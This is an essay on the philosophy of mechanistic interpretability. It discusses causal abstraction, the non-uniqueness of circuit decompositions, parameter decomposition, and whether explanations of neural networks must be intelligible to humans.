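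Features could still explain behaviour if this conclusion is right. A part can have a role without being basic, as a piston does in an engine, and its content can depend on other things. Even if a feature represents Texas only because of how it relates to features for Dallas, Austin and other states, researchers could still replace it with one for California and correctly predict the answer "Sacramento". Holism about what gives a part its meaning is therefore compatible with that part having a definite role in a particular computation.

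Grindrod's view depends on being able to count the features. Between any two directions in activation space there is a third, so if every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many, and it is hard to see how they could form a network of separate items. He replies that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between the one for salt and the one for air conditioning. That fits intuitions about meaning that come from human language, but a model might use a direction for which people have no concept. Researchers would have to intervene on the direction to find out.

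## What if several decompositions fit the same network?

When researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento, as their account predicted. A successful prediction shows that an account fits the network, but a quite different account might have made the same prediction. To find out how often that happens, we need to define precisely what it means for an account to fit.

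### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in one sense we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, since we can read its weights and calculate its activations. We lack an algorithm that people can follow and that is also true of the network. Under their theory of causal abstraction, a readable algorithm explains a network if interventions on the algorithm and matching interventions on the network give matching results.

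Their worked example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm for this has three variables besides the inputs:

- Y₁ records whether the first two shapes are the same.
- Y₂ records whether the last two shapes are the same.
- Z, the answer, is true if Y₁ and Y₂ agree.

To compare the algorithm with a network, we need a mapping that assigns each variable its own group of units, ignores any units left over, and translates each group's activations into a value of its variable. Suppose a network codes the four shapes as numbers a, b, c and d, and has two units that compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). Both are 0 if the first two shapes are the same, and one is positive if they differ. We can assign this pair of units to Y₁, translating (0, 0) as "same" and any other values that occur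 as "different". Two similar units can stand for Y₂.

We can test the mapping by copying activations from one input's run into another's, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the answer is "false" because the first pair matches and the second doesn't. Suppose a second input starts with a square and a triangle. If we copy its value of Y₁ into the algorithm's run on the first input, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer becomes "true". If the mapping is right, copying the activations of the two units for Y₁ should make the network answer "true" as well.

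In symbols, let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ the translation from activations to variables. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every i that has a match,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

Millière and Buckner note that researchers working with large language models aim for an approximate version. These researchers usually report the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. We will call this proportion the swap accuracy.

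Because single units are often polysemantic, Geiger and colleagues also allow a reversible change of coordinates before grouping the units. In one of their examples, a 20-degree rotation mixes two inputs, so each of two units holds some of both. Rotating back by 20 degrees gives each input its own coordinate. For trained networks, a search procedure can learn the rotation that gives the highest swap accuracy.

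This standard combines the causal requirement with the contribution requirement. The swaps test whether the parts produce the behaviour, and the algorithm gives each part a role that someone can follow. If only one algorithm could pass, the standard would also determine which decomposition is correct.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one decomposition can fit a network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. It was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

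They first looked for circuits by deleting all but part of the network and checking whether that part still computed exclusive-or. In 85 cases it did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. There is often more than one way to do this. A unit with activations 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs computes "or" if we divide them between 0 and 1, and "and" if we divide them between 1 and 2. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

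They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for a place in the network where it fitted. They tested two of the 56 logical formulas for exclusive-or that they could have tried. One checks that at least one input is on but not both, and the other checks whether only the first or only the second is on. The search found 159 mappings with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

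The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with various logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

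These counts depend on which explanations are considered incompatible. Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition is broad, and their method counts two circuits separately even if one contains the other. A value computed in one layer may also be passed on to the next, so two locations for the same variable need not conflict. Deleting everything outside a circuit shows that the circuit can compute exclusive-or by itself, but not that the intact network relies on it.

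On the other hand, the search missed other possible explanations, because it considered only two-valued variables and, when interpreting circuits, only gates located in single units. The result for the two algorithms is also hard to dismiss, because swaps are supposed to show which algorithm a network uses, and here both algorithms had perfect scores.

### When the mapping does the work

The mappings in that experiment were simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if a mapping can be as complicated as we like. Most researchers allow only linear changes of coordinates, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction requires only that the change be reversible. Sutter and colleagues proved that, without the linear restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly under five assumptions:

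1. We could list the possible inputs one by one, as we could with texts.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so no information about the input is lost.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each output that might be needed.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to give every variable in the algorithm its own group.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

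The theorem also covers only swaps that use values some input or earlier swap could produce, which are the swaps researchers normally make.

These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

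The assumptions also suggest why the theorem holds. Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the value of each of the algorithm's variables from them. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such mappings can be learned, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person named. They used a reversible neural network with up to eight layers as the mapping.

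With this mapping, models with random weights reached almost perfect swap accuracy, although they could not do the task. The mapping also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these cases because they violate its fifth assumption. With a linear mapping, by contrast, swap accuracy in the largest model came close to perfect only at the end of training, and it rose roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.

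In practice, though, a complicated mapping did not make every algorithm fit. On hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and then works out the answer. Its swap accuracy stayed at about 50%, even with a complicated mapping. They suspect the mapping was still not powerful enough.

Without limits on the mapping, a perfect match may be uninformative about the network. But limits alone don't guarantee a single answer, because Méloux and colleagues found many perfect matches using only groups of units and ranges of activations.

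### Should the mapping be intelligible?

The obvious response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only linear mappings. They think this is reasonable when there is evidence that the network represents the relevant features linearly. But they also cite strong evidence that networks represent some features nonlinearly, and a linear mapping could miss those. Researchers who allow more complicated mappings have to weigh accuracy against complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

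Intelligibility might provide the missing limit if it were required of the mapping, so that a person could follow how a pattern of activations translates into a value of a variable. Requiring only a readable algorithm wouldn't be enough, because all the algorithms in these experiments are readable. The requirement on the mapping would exclude the eight-layer mapping, which is itself a neural network in need of explanation.

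However, requiring mappings to be simple would not rule out any of the 159 found in the exclusive-or experiment, since each is easy to state, but it could rule out a correct one. If a network stores a variable in a complicated form and its later layers decode it, an accurate mapping has to be complicated too. The mappings onto random models are wrong because they perform a computation that the models do not.

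Researchers can test for this without asking whether anyone understands the mapping. One test is to fit the same kind of mapping to a network with random weights. If it does just as well there, its success with the trained network is not evidence of anything learned in training. Another test is to try the mapping on new inputs that vary whatever should be irrelevant if the explanation is right. Sutter and colleagues found that a mapping worked on new sentences with familiar names, but swap accuracy was low for names that had not been used to fit it. The mapping had probably picked up facts about particular names instead of a general variable for who was named first.

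Intelligibility still helps here, because a person who can follow a mapping can see whether it reads a variable from the network or computes the variable itself. But this is a way to check that the network does what the explanation claims, which is a causal question.

### Looking for the simplest parts

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also give causal evidence that the components it leaves out don't matter. Parameter decomposition makes this a condition on the parts themselves and adds a preference for simple parts. It divides a network's weights, not its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reasons that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

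*Interpretability in Parameter Space* aims for the shortest description of the components that a network uses on each input. It therefore penalises components that span more layers than necessary, or whose matrices have a higher rank, meaning roughly that they work along more independent directions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later version to a complete, though small, language model with 67 million parameters. Each of their parts is a matrix of rank one, which measures a layer's activity along one direction and writes the result along another. They trained the parts to meet four criteria:

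- **Faithfulness to the weights:** the parts add up to the original weights, apart from a remainder that training keeps small.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few parts as possible for any one input.
- **Faithfulness to the mechanism:** removing the parts it does not need, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- **Simplicity:** each part does as little as possible.

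The third criterion is the strictest. If one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher who removed them only together would conclude that neither is necessary. But removing just one changes the score, so both are necessary by the third criterion.

To apply it, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second network to estimate each part's importance for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then multiplied each part by a number between its importance and 1, and required the model's output to stay nearly the same. The less important a part was, the further it could be turned down, so a part with importance 0 could take any strength from 0 to 1. There are too many combinations of these numbers to try them all, so they used some chosen at random and others chosen by a search to change the output as much as possible.

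The resulting decomposition used about 10,000 parts, with an average of 205 needed for each token. The four criteria don't include meaning, yet many parts were easy to interpret. In the model's second layer, for example, one part is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and another on the word "it". Together they help the model detect "it" followed by such a verb. Both parts span several attention heads, so someone who studied the heads separately would have missed them.

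The table shows how well the parts reproduced the model. A lower loss means better predictions of the next token.

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All parts fully on, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Less important parts weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 |

The last version predicts text about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. The third criterion also held only approximately. A 20-step search for a damaging combination made the output differ moderately from the original (a divergence of 0.83), but a 160-step search produced a divergence of 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches might not be desirable, but the parts they call unnecessary can clearly affect the output in some combinations.

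SAE features split as the dictionary grows, and the method did better on this problem. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many parts available, and each time it used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them. (This count includes parts active at least once in every million tokens, whereas the figure of 10,000 came from a different test.) Transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. The difference probably comes from the third criterion. If the method replaced one part with many narrow copies, training would switch on some of the supposedly unnecessary copies and spoil the output. The number of parts therefore seems to depend more on the network than on the size the researcher chooses, although a stable number does not prove that every run found the same parts.

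The choice of parts still depends on how we measure simplicity. Requiring each part to have rank one was not enough, because some parts seemed to be involved in two unrelated computations, one when the activity they measured was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty for parts that the model needs often. They say they are not confident that this is the best choice, and a different penalty might have produced different parts.

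Simplicity does not always single out one explanation either. It did not in Méloux and colleagues' networks, and they ask why one extra unit should be enough to rule out an entirely different account. Redundant parts cause a further problem. If either of two equally simple parts is enough to produce the right answer, we could call the first necessary and the second unnecessary, or the reverse, and both choices would satisfy the criteria. The decomposition lists the same parts either way, but we cannot use it to decide which one to credit with the answer.

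### Can a decomposition be wrong if several are right?

Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of decomposition as "carving neural networks at their joints". Williams and colleagues object that this assumes a network has one natural set of joints, regardless of what we want to explain. In biology, mechanisms are nested inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a simple step in an account of a brain circuit, but it can also be explained by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both mechanisms are real, and which matters more depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need a different decomposition from someone who wants to detect deception or understand how the model generalises.

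On this pluralist view, feature splitting is not necessarily a failure, since broad and narrow features may suit different purposes. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Bushnaq and colleagues do look for a network's mechanisms, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the existence of such mechanisms outside toy networks is a philosophical assumption.

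The examples from biology do not fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately kept the purpose and the kind of simplification the same. When two accounts still differ, an experiment can decide between them if they imply different results for some possible intervention. For instance, two accounts that place exclusive-or in different units may differ on what happens when we damage one of those units in the intact network. Perfect swap accuracy doesn't rule this out, because swaps use only activations that the network produces anyway.

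If two accounts predict the same result for every intervention, we can treat them as equivalent descriptions of the network and use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

Pluralism still allows a decomposition to be wrong. The clock account of modular addition is wrong about a network that uses the pizza method, because it predicts that the distance between the inputs will not affect the scores. Choosing a different level of detail would not make that prediction true.

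Pluralism would be too permissive if researchers could choose the purpose after seeing the results. Someone whose mapping failed on new names could say that it was only meant for the old ones. Researchers therefore need to say in advance which inputs and interventions an account should cover. An account meant only to predict ordinary text can ignore details that matter to someone who wants to edit the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, edited weights by hand to change how their model predicts words for emotions.

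The mappings onto random language models would not explain those models for any purpose. They give the right answer after nearly every swap, but only the mapping, not the model, has learned to identify who receives the mango.

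## Can a decomposition explain if no human understands its parts?

Suppose a search program divides a language model into ten thousand parts, and the division passes every causal test. The parts add up to the model's weights, the parts identified as unnecessary are unnecessary, and every intervention has the predicted effect. But nobody can say what most of the parts do for the task. Whether this division explains the model's answers depends on what an explanation is. Some philosophers think it is a set of facts, which would explain the behaviour even if nobody knew them. Others think explaining is something people do, and requires someone who can use the result.

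### Explanations as facts

Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, distinguishes four uses of the word "explain", using the example of a nerve cell's electrical pulse. A teacher called Jon explains the pulse to his class. The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane explains the pulse. So do Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, and so, in a slightly strained sense, does Jon's mental picture of the pulse. We can't mix these uses by saying that Jon and the ions explain the pulse, because Jon lectures about it and the ions produce it.

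Craver thinks that the use about ions, which he calls ontic, has to come first in a theory of explanation. Suppose Jon gives a clear lecture in which tiny black holes inside the cell cause the pulse, and the students understand him. The only thing wrong with his explanation is that cells contain no black holes, so a theory of good explanations has to refer to the facts. Jon might also give an accurate lecture that confuses everyone. For Craver, Jon has then failed to communicate the explanation, but it is still true.

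The table applies the four uses to the ten thousand parts.

| What does the explaining | Craver's example | Do parts that nobody understands explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The flow of ions | Yes, if they really produce the behaviour |
| A text or model | The equations | Yes for Craver, if it describes those facts |
| A mental representation | Jon's picture of the pulse | No, because nobody has one |
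| An act of communication | Jon's lecture | No, because no audience could follow it |

The ontic view therefore supports something close to the causal requirement, but it must also limit which facts count as an explanation. If any facts that produce an output explain it, we can already explain everything a network does by listing all its weights and activations. Craver avoids this by requiring an explanatory model to contain all the relevant information about the phenomenon and nothing else. But it is hard to say what is relevant without mentioning anyone's interests. Every atom in a nerve cell affects something, and we can leave most of them out only after deciding which behaviour to explain and how precisely.

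### Explanation as something people do

Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen take the opposite view. Craver quotes them as calling explanation "essentially a cognitive activity", which works with representations of mechanisms, not the mechanisms themselves. Wright (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation without the ontic conception*, denies that "explain" is ambiguous in the way Craver needs. He argues that talk of facts explaining things is shorthand. "The ions explain the pulse" would then mean something like "we can explain the pulse by citing the ions", just as "the fingerprints convicted him" means that a jury convicted him because of the fingerprints.

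*Ontic Explanation Is Either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* (2018) argues that when we call an explanation good or bad, we must be judging a representation, because ions crossing a membrane do not aim to meet any standard. Craver could agree that we judge representations and still insist that the facts decide whether they meet the standard. Both sides agree that the black-hole lecture fails, but they disagree about whether a true account that nobody can use is an explanation.

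Bokulich goes further in *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016) and argues that even what we explain is, in the first instance, a particular research project's representation of the phenomenon. This fits the difference between behaviour and task, since someone who describes a model as adding will ask how it carries digits, a question that may not occur to someone who describes it as predicting words.

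The philosopher Henk de Regt has worked out in most detail what people need in order to explain something. A review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* gives one of his main arguments as follows:

1. Science aims to provide correct explanations.
2. To provide them, scientists have to use intelligible theories.
3. So science needs intelligible theories to achieve its aims.

De Regt argues in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values* that a theory is intelligible if scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully. The same theory can therefore be intelligible to one group but not another, or become intelligible as people learn. In *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009), he defends the importance of these practical matters against philosophers such as Carl Hempel, who treated them as irrelevant to whether an explanation is good.

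De Regt's condition applies to the theory scientists use to build an explanation, not to each part the explanation mentions. This fits the modular addition network, whose cosines make sense only to someone who can use the angle-sum identity.

The second step of de Regt's argument is less secure when a computer does most of the building. Bushnaq and colleagues found the parts of their language model by training them to meet four criteria, none of which concerns meaning. They had to understand the theory behind those criteria, so the second step may still be true of their work. But in that case the step requires only that someone understands the method for finding the parts. The contribution requirement is stricter, because someone must also understand what the parts do.

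Being able to use a theory is also not enough. De Regt (2015) argues in *Scientific understanding* that understanding a phenomenon depends crucially on having an intelligible theory, not a true one, because scientists often learn from idealised or even fictional models. But a researcher could use the intelligible clock formula to make many good predictions about a network that uses the pizza method, and still be wrong about how the network adds.

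Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, uses de Regt's own distinctions to separate these cases. People can feel that they understand, know how to use a theory, or understand the phenomenon itself, which requires an adequate explanation. Someone with a false theory can have the first two without the third. Thompson treats intelligibility as a constraint on the search for explanations, like a penalty added during training to favour some solutions over others. She writes that a true explanation sent by aliens would still be true even if no human learned anything from it, but she accepts that an explanation has no impact until some people understand it.

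Thompson's aliens show that truth doesn't depend on us, which de Regt can accept. The example settles the dispute only if we already accept that a true description of the causes is an explanation. The two sides may partly be using "explanation" to mean different things. Even so, the definition researchers choose affects what they aim for. Someone who accepts the ontic view can stop when the ten thousand parts have passed their tests, but someone who follows de Regt still has to find a way for people to understand them.

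*Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues including both Craver and Burnston, leaves the dispute open. It recommends asking what has to be intelligible, to whom, and how much. A model may be hard to understand, or its mapping to the target may be, and both problems arise for decompositions. When Sutter and colleagues used an eight-layer network as their mapping, the algorithm was readable but the mapping was not. It is obvious how the ten thousand parts make up the weights, but not what they do. An unreadable mapping is the more serious problem, because it may be doing the computation itself. If the parts are obscure but clearly belong to the network, at least we know where the computation happens.

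### Is intelligibility a condition or a merit?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks. A valid explanation has to meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** it is about the network itself, not a larger system that contains it, such as a chatbot that can use a search engine.
- **Ontic:** it refers to real entities inside the network.
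- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows a continuous chain of causes to the behaviour, without gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

They use "ontic" less strictly than Craver does. Craver takes an ontic explanation to be the facts themselves, whereas they take it to be an account that refers to real things, which Wright could accept too. They also want an explanation to predict activations close to the network's real ones at every layer. An account that gets only the final outputs right is not faithful in this sense.

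None of the four conditions mentions understanding. In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, add a list of virtues for choosing between valid explanations:

| Virtue | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The known data are probable if the explanation is true |
| Precision | The explanation makes narrow predictions |
| Prior probability | The explanation is likely given what we already know |
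| Consistency | It does not contradict itself |
| Simplicity | It has few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates it |
| Fruitfulness | It also predicts data that were not available when someone proposed it |
| Falsifiability | It makes testable predictions |
| Being hard to vary | No small edit gives a better balance of accuracy and complexity |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about networks |

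They divide accuracy into how well an explanation predicts each observation by itself and how much it gains by connecting them, which they call co-explanation. For two observations x₁ and x₂ and an explanation E, the gain is

log [P(x₁ and x₂, given E) / (P(x₁, given E) × P(x₂, given E))].

Suppose a network answers two questions correctly. One account assigns both questions to the same part, so the network should get both right or both wrong, with equal probability. Each right answer then has a probability of ½, and so does the pair. Dividing the probability of the pair by the product of the separate probabilities gives ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, and the gain is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, which is 1. Another account gives each question its own part, and each part works half the time, independently of the other. The ratio is then 1 and the gain is 0. Precision can be split in the same way, and the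 share that comes from connecting observations is called unification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think current accounts of circuits do badly on both measures, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time.

Intelligibility is also missing from this list. A virtue has to be a sign that an explanation is true, and being easy to follow is not obviously such a sign. The same doubt applies to simplicity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi count among the three most important virtues. Thompson cites the objection that always preferring simple theories can no more track a complex truth than a thermometer stuck at zero can track the temperature. There may be reasons to expect trained networks to have simple mechanisms, but this would have to be shown for networks in particular.

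So Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't list intelligibility as a condition or a merit, but it reappears in their general account of what explanations are. They describe an explanation as a compression of the data that helps someone understand, and they doubt that a zip file usually qualifies, although it compresses data very well. If we take this literally, the ten thousand parts aren't an explanation, whether or not they meet the four conditions. The conditions then only separate mechanistic explanations from other kinds, and intelligibility is an unstated condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the best explanation depends on which concepts people already have and what they want to do with it.

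Ayonrinde and Jaburi's confidence that suitable explanations exist rests on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its weak form, the principle is that people can understand most of what is important for the behaviour of a system such as a trained network. In its strong form, it is that they can understand everything important. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which people could not understand with any amount of effort or translation. Concepts that people merely lack words for are not alien in this sense, since people can learn new words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the field needs at least the weak form but offer no argument that it is true.

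Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest an analogy with general-purpose computers. Any such computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, so perhaps any mind above a certain level can understand any other of the same kind. But imitation is much easier than understanding. Someone with a pencil and unlimited time could calculate every activation in a language model and know no more about why it gives its answers. The analogy needs a definition of explanatory power that works as well as the one for computing power, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave that to others.

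The evidence so far is mixed. Chess grandmasters learned some concepts that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, which supports optimism about at least one program far better than any human at its task. But Wu and colleagues claimed to understand only about half of their networks, even though the networks only combined shuffles of five items. It may be that nobody has found the right account of the rest yet, and failing to understand a concept for a few years doesn't show that it is alien.

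### Explanations that a machine can check

A computer might still be able to use an explanation that people can't follow. In the method of compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, researchers turn an account of a network into a program that calculates a proven minimum for the network's accuracy. A good proof gives a minimum close to the true accuracy (it is tight) and takes little computation (it is compact). These goals conflict because the tightest proof runs the network on every possible input, which soon becomes impossibly slow. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Gross and colleagues found that faithful accounts of a network's mechanism lead to tighter minimums and shorter proofs.

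The earlier example of adding modulo 7 shows how an account can do this. With two frequencies, the clock formula gives the correct answer a score of 2.00 and the next-best answers 0.40, so the correct answer always leads by 1.60. A trained network would follow the formula only roughly. Suppose that, in an invented network, each score differs from the formula's by one error that depends on the first input and another that depends on the second. The proof then has four steps:

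1. For each possible first input, find the largest error it causes in any score. Say this is 0.5 for the number 6 and at most 0.3 for the others.
2. Do the same for the second input. Say the largest error is 0.4.
3. If the first input is not 6, no score is off by more than 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Even if the correct answer loses 0.7 and a rival gains 0.7, the correct answer still leads by 1.60 − 1.40 = 0.20, so the network must be right.
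4. If the first input is 6, the errors could reach 0.9. The correct answer could then fall behind by 0.20, so the proof guarantees nothing.

The network is therefore guaranteed to be right on at least 42 of the 49 pairs, or about 86%. It may be right on all 49, since the worst errors may never occur together. The table compares this method with trying every input, and shows how the work grows for numbers modulo 113.

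| Proof | Values to calculate, modulo 7 | Values to calculate, modulo 113 | Guaranteed accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every pair | 343 | 1,442,897 | 100%, if the network is always right |
| Clock formula and largest errors | 98 | 25,538 | 86% |

Now suppose a researcher discovers that the error caused by the number 6 raises the scores of all seven candidates by the same amount. We can ignore this error because it can't change which candidate scores highest. Only the second input's error is left, so the correct answer always leads by at least 1.60 − 0.80 = 0.80. The guarantee rises to 100% with hardly any extra work because the researcher understands more about the network.

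The program uses the clock formula as a list of numbers to compare with the network's scores. Another formula with equally small errors would work just as well, even if no mathematician could understand it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, seeks to explain networks formally, without needing any person to follow the explanations. Human understanding would then no longer limit the size of an explanation.

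Nobody yet knows how to apply compact proofs to much larger models and still get an informative lower bound on accuracy. The proofs also need a precise definition of a correct answer, which exists for addition but not for most of what people ask language models to do. Wu and colleagues warned, when discussing the class account of group multiplication, that a weak guarantee doesn't always mean the account behind it is poor.

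Someone who receives a guarantee from such a program knows that the network is reliable, but not why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly compare a black-box model to an oracle, which we can trust only for outside reasons such as its past record. A proof is a much better reason than a record because it covers inputs that nobody has tried, and it may be all we need for many practical purposes. But a tight proof need not contain an explanation. Running every pair proves the network's accuracy exactly, but we learn no more about its method than we would from a table of inputs and outputs. If a machine-readable account counts as an explanation on Craver's view, that is because it describes the real causes, not because the proof succeeds.

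### Explaining a network without its parts

We might also give up on the parts and explain the network by something simpler. Thompson describes an argument by Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording that any meaningful understanding of a network must be compact enough for a person to take in, as a textbook is. Nobody can think about the interactions of 100 trillion synapses at once, and a full list of a large model's weights would be no more helpful. Lillicrap and Kording look for understanding in the much shorter recipe for making the network, which consists of an objective, an architecture and a learning rule.

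In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) set out a research programme in this spirit, called learning mechanics. They add the training data to the list of ingredients and point out that researchers can inspect all of them, so the obstacle is complexity rather than secrecy. They hope for a theory like those of physics, with simple laws for quantities such as a network's overall performance. It would mostly describe broad statistics and average cases. They expect it to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology.

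Thompson reports Wesley Salmon's distinction between explaining what led to an event and explaining what the event consisted of. To explain the destruction of Hiroshima, we have to say how a plane carried the bomb there and dropped it, and also how a nuclear chain reaction works. Similarly, an account of training explains how a network came to have its abilities, while a decomposition describes what happens when the network uses them, so neither can replace the other.

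Some questions are better answered without describing the parts. In one of Thompson's examples, many nerve cells with very different molecules respond to electrical current in the same general way. A single simplified model can show what they have in common only by leaving out the molecules that distinguish them. Likewise, if networks with different designs keep learning similar things, a list of the parts in one of them won't explain the similarity. A theory of training may explain it better, even for people who can follow the details.

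The task itself may also explain a good deal. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who defend neural networks as models of the brain's visual system, argue that a task constrains anything that performs it. If there are few ways to do a difficult task, we can learn a lot about any system that does it from the task alone. But the task does not always determine the method, since the clock and pizza networks learned to do modular addition in different ways. Modular addition is easy, though, so it is not a strong test of a claim about difficult tasks.

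Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more general case in 2025 against explaining AI from the bottom up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that it may be difficult or even impossible to turn low-level explanations into higher-level ones, and note that nobody knows in general whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics. However, Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms contain other mechanisms, which suggests that researchers do not have to begin with the smallest parts. Even if we can't understand those, we may still understand larger ones, such as the Texas group of several features that Lindsey and colleagues tested.

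Accounts of a model's training and task explain least about individual outputs. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and gets 95. Its training rewarded correct predictions of text, and correct sums are common in text, which explains why it would tend to be right. But we can't tell from this that the model combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit. The training objective would be even less help in explaining an answer of 85, because training favoured a different answer.

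A complete history of training would fill this gap in one sense, because the initial weights, the learning rule and every training text, in order, determine the final weights and so the answer to any prompt. But this history is enormous, and the recipe that Lillicrap and Kording prefer is short only because it leaves out nearly all of it. Someone who repeated the whole training run would get the same model and the same answer, but would still have to look inside the model to find out how it reached that answer.
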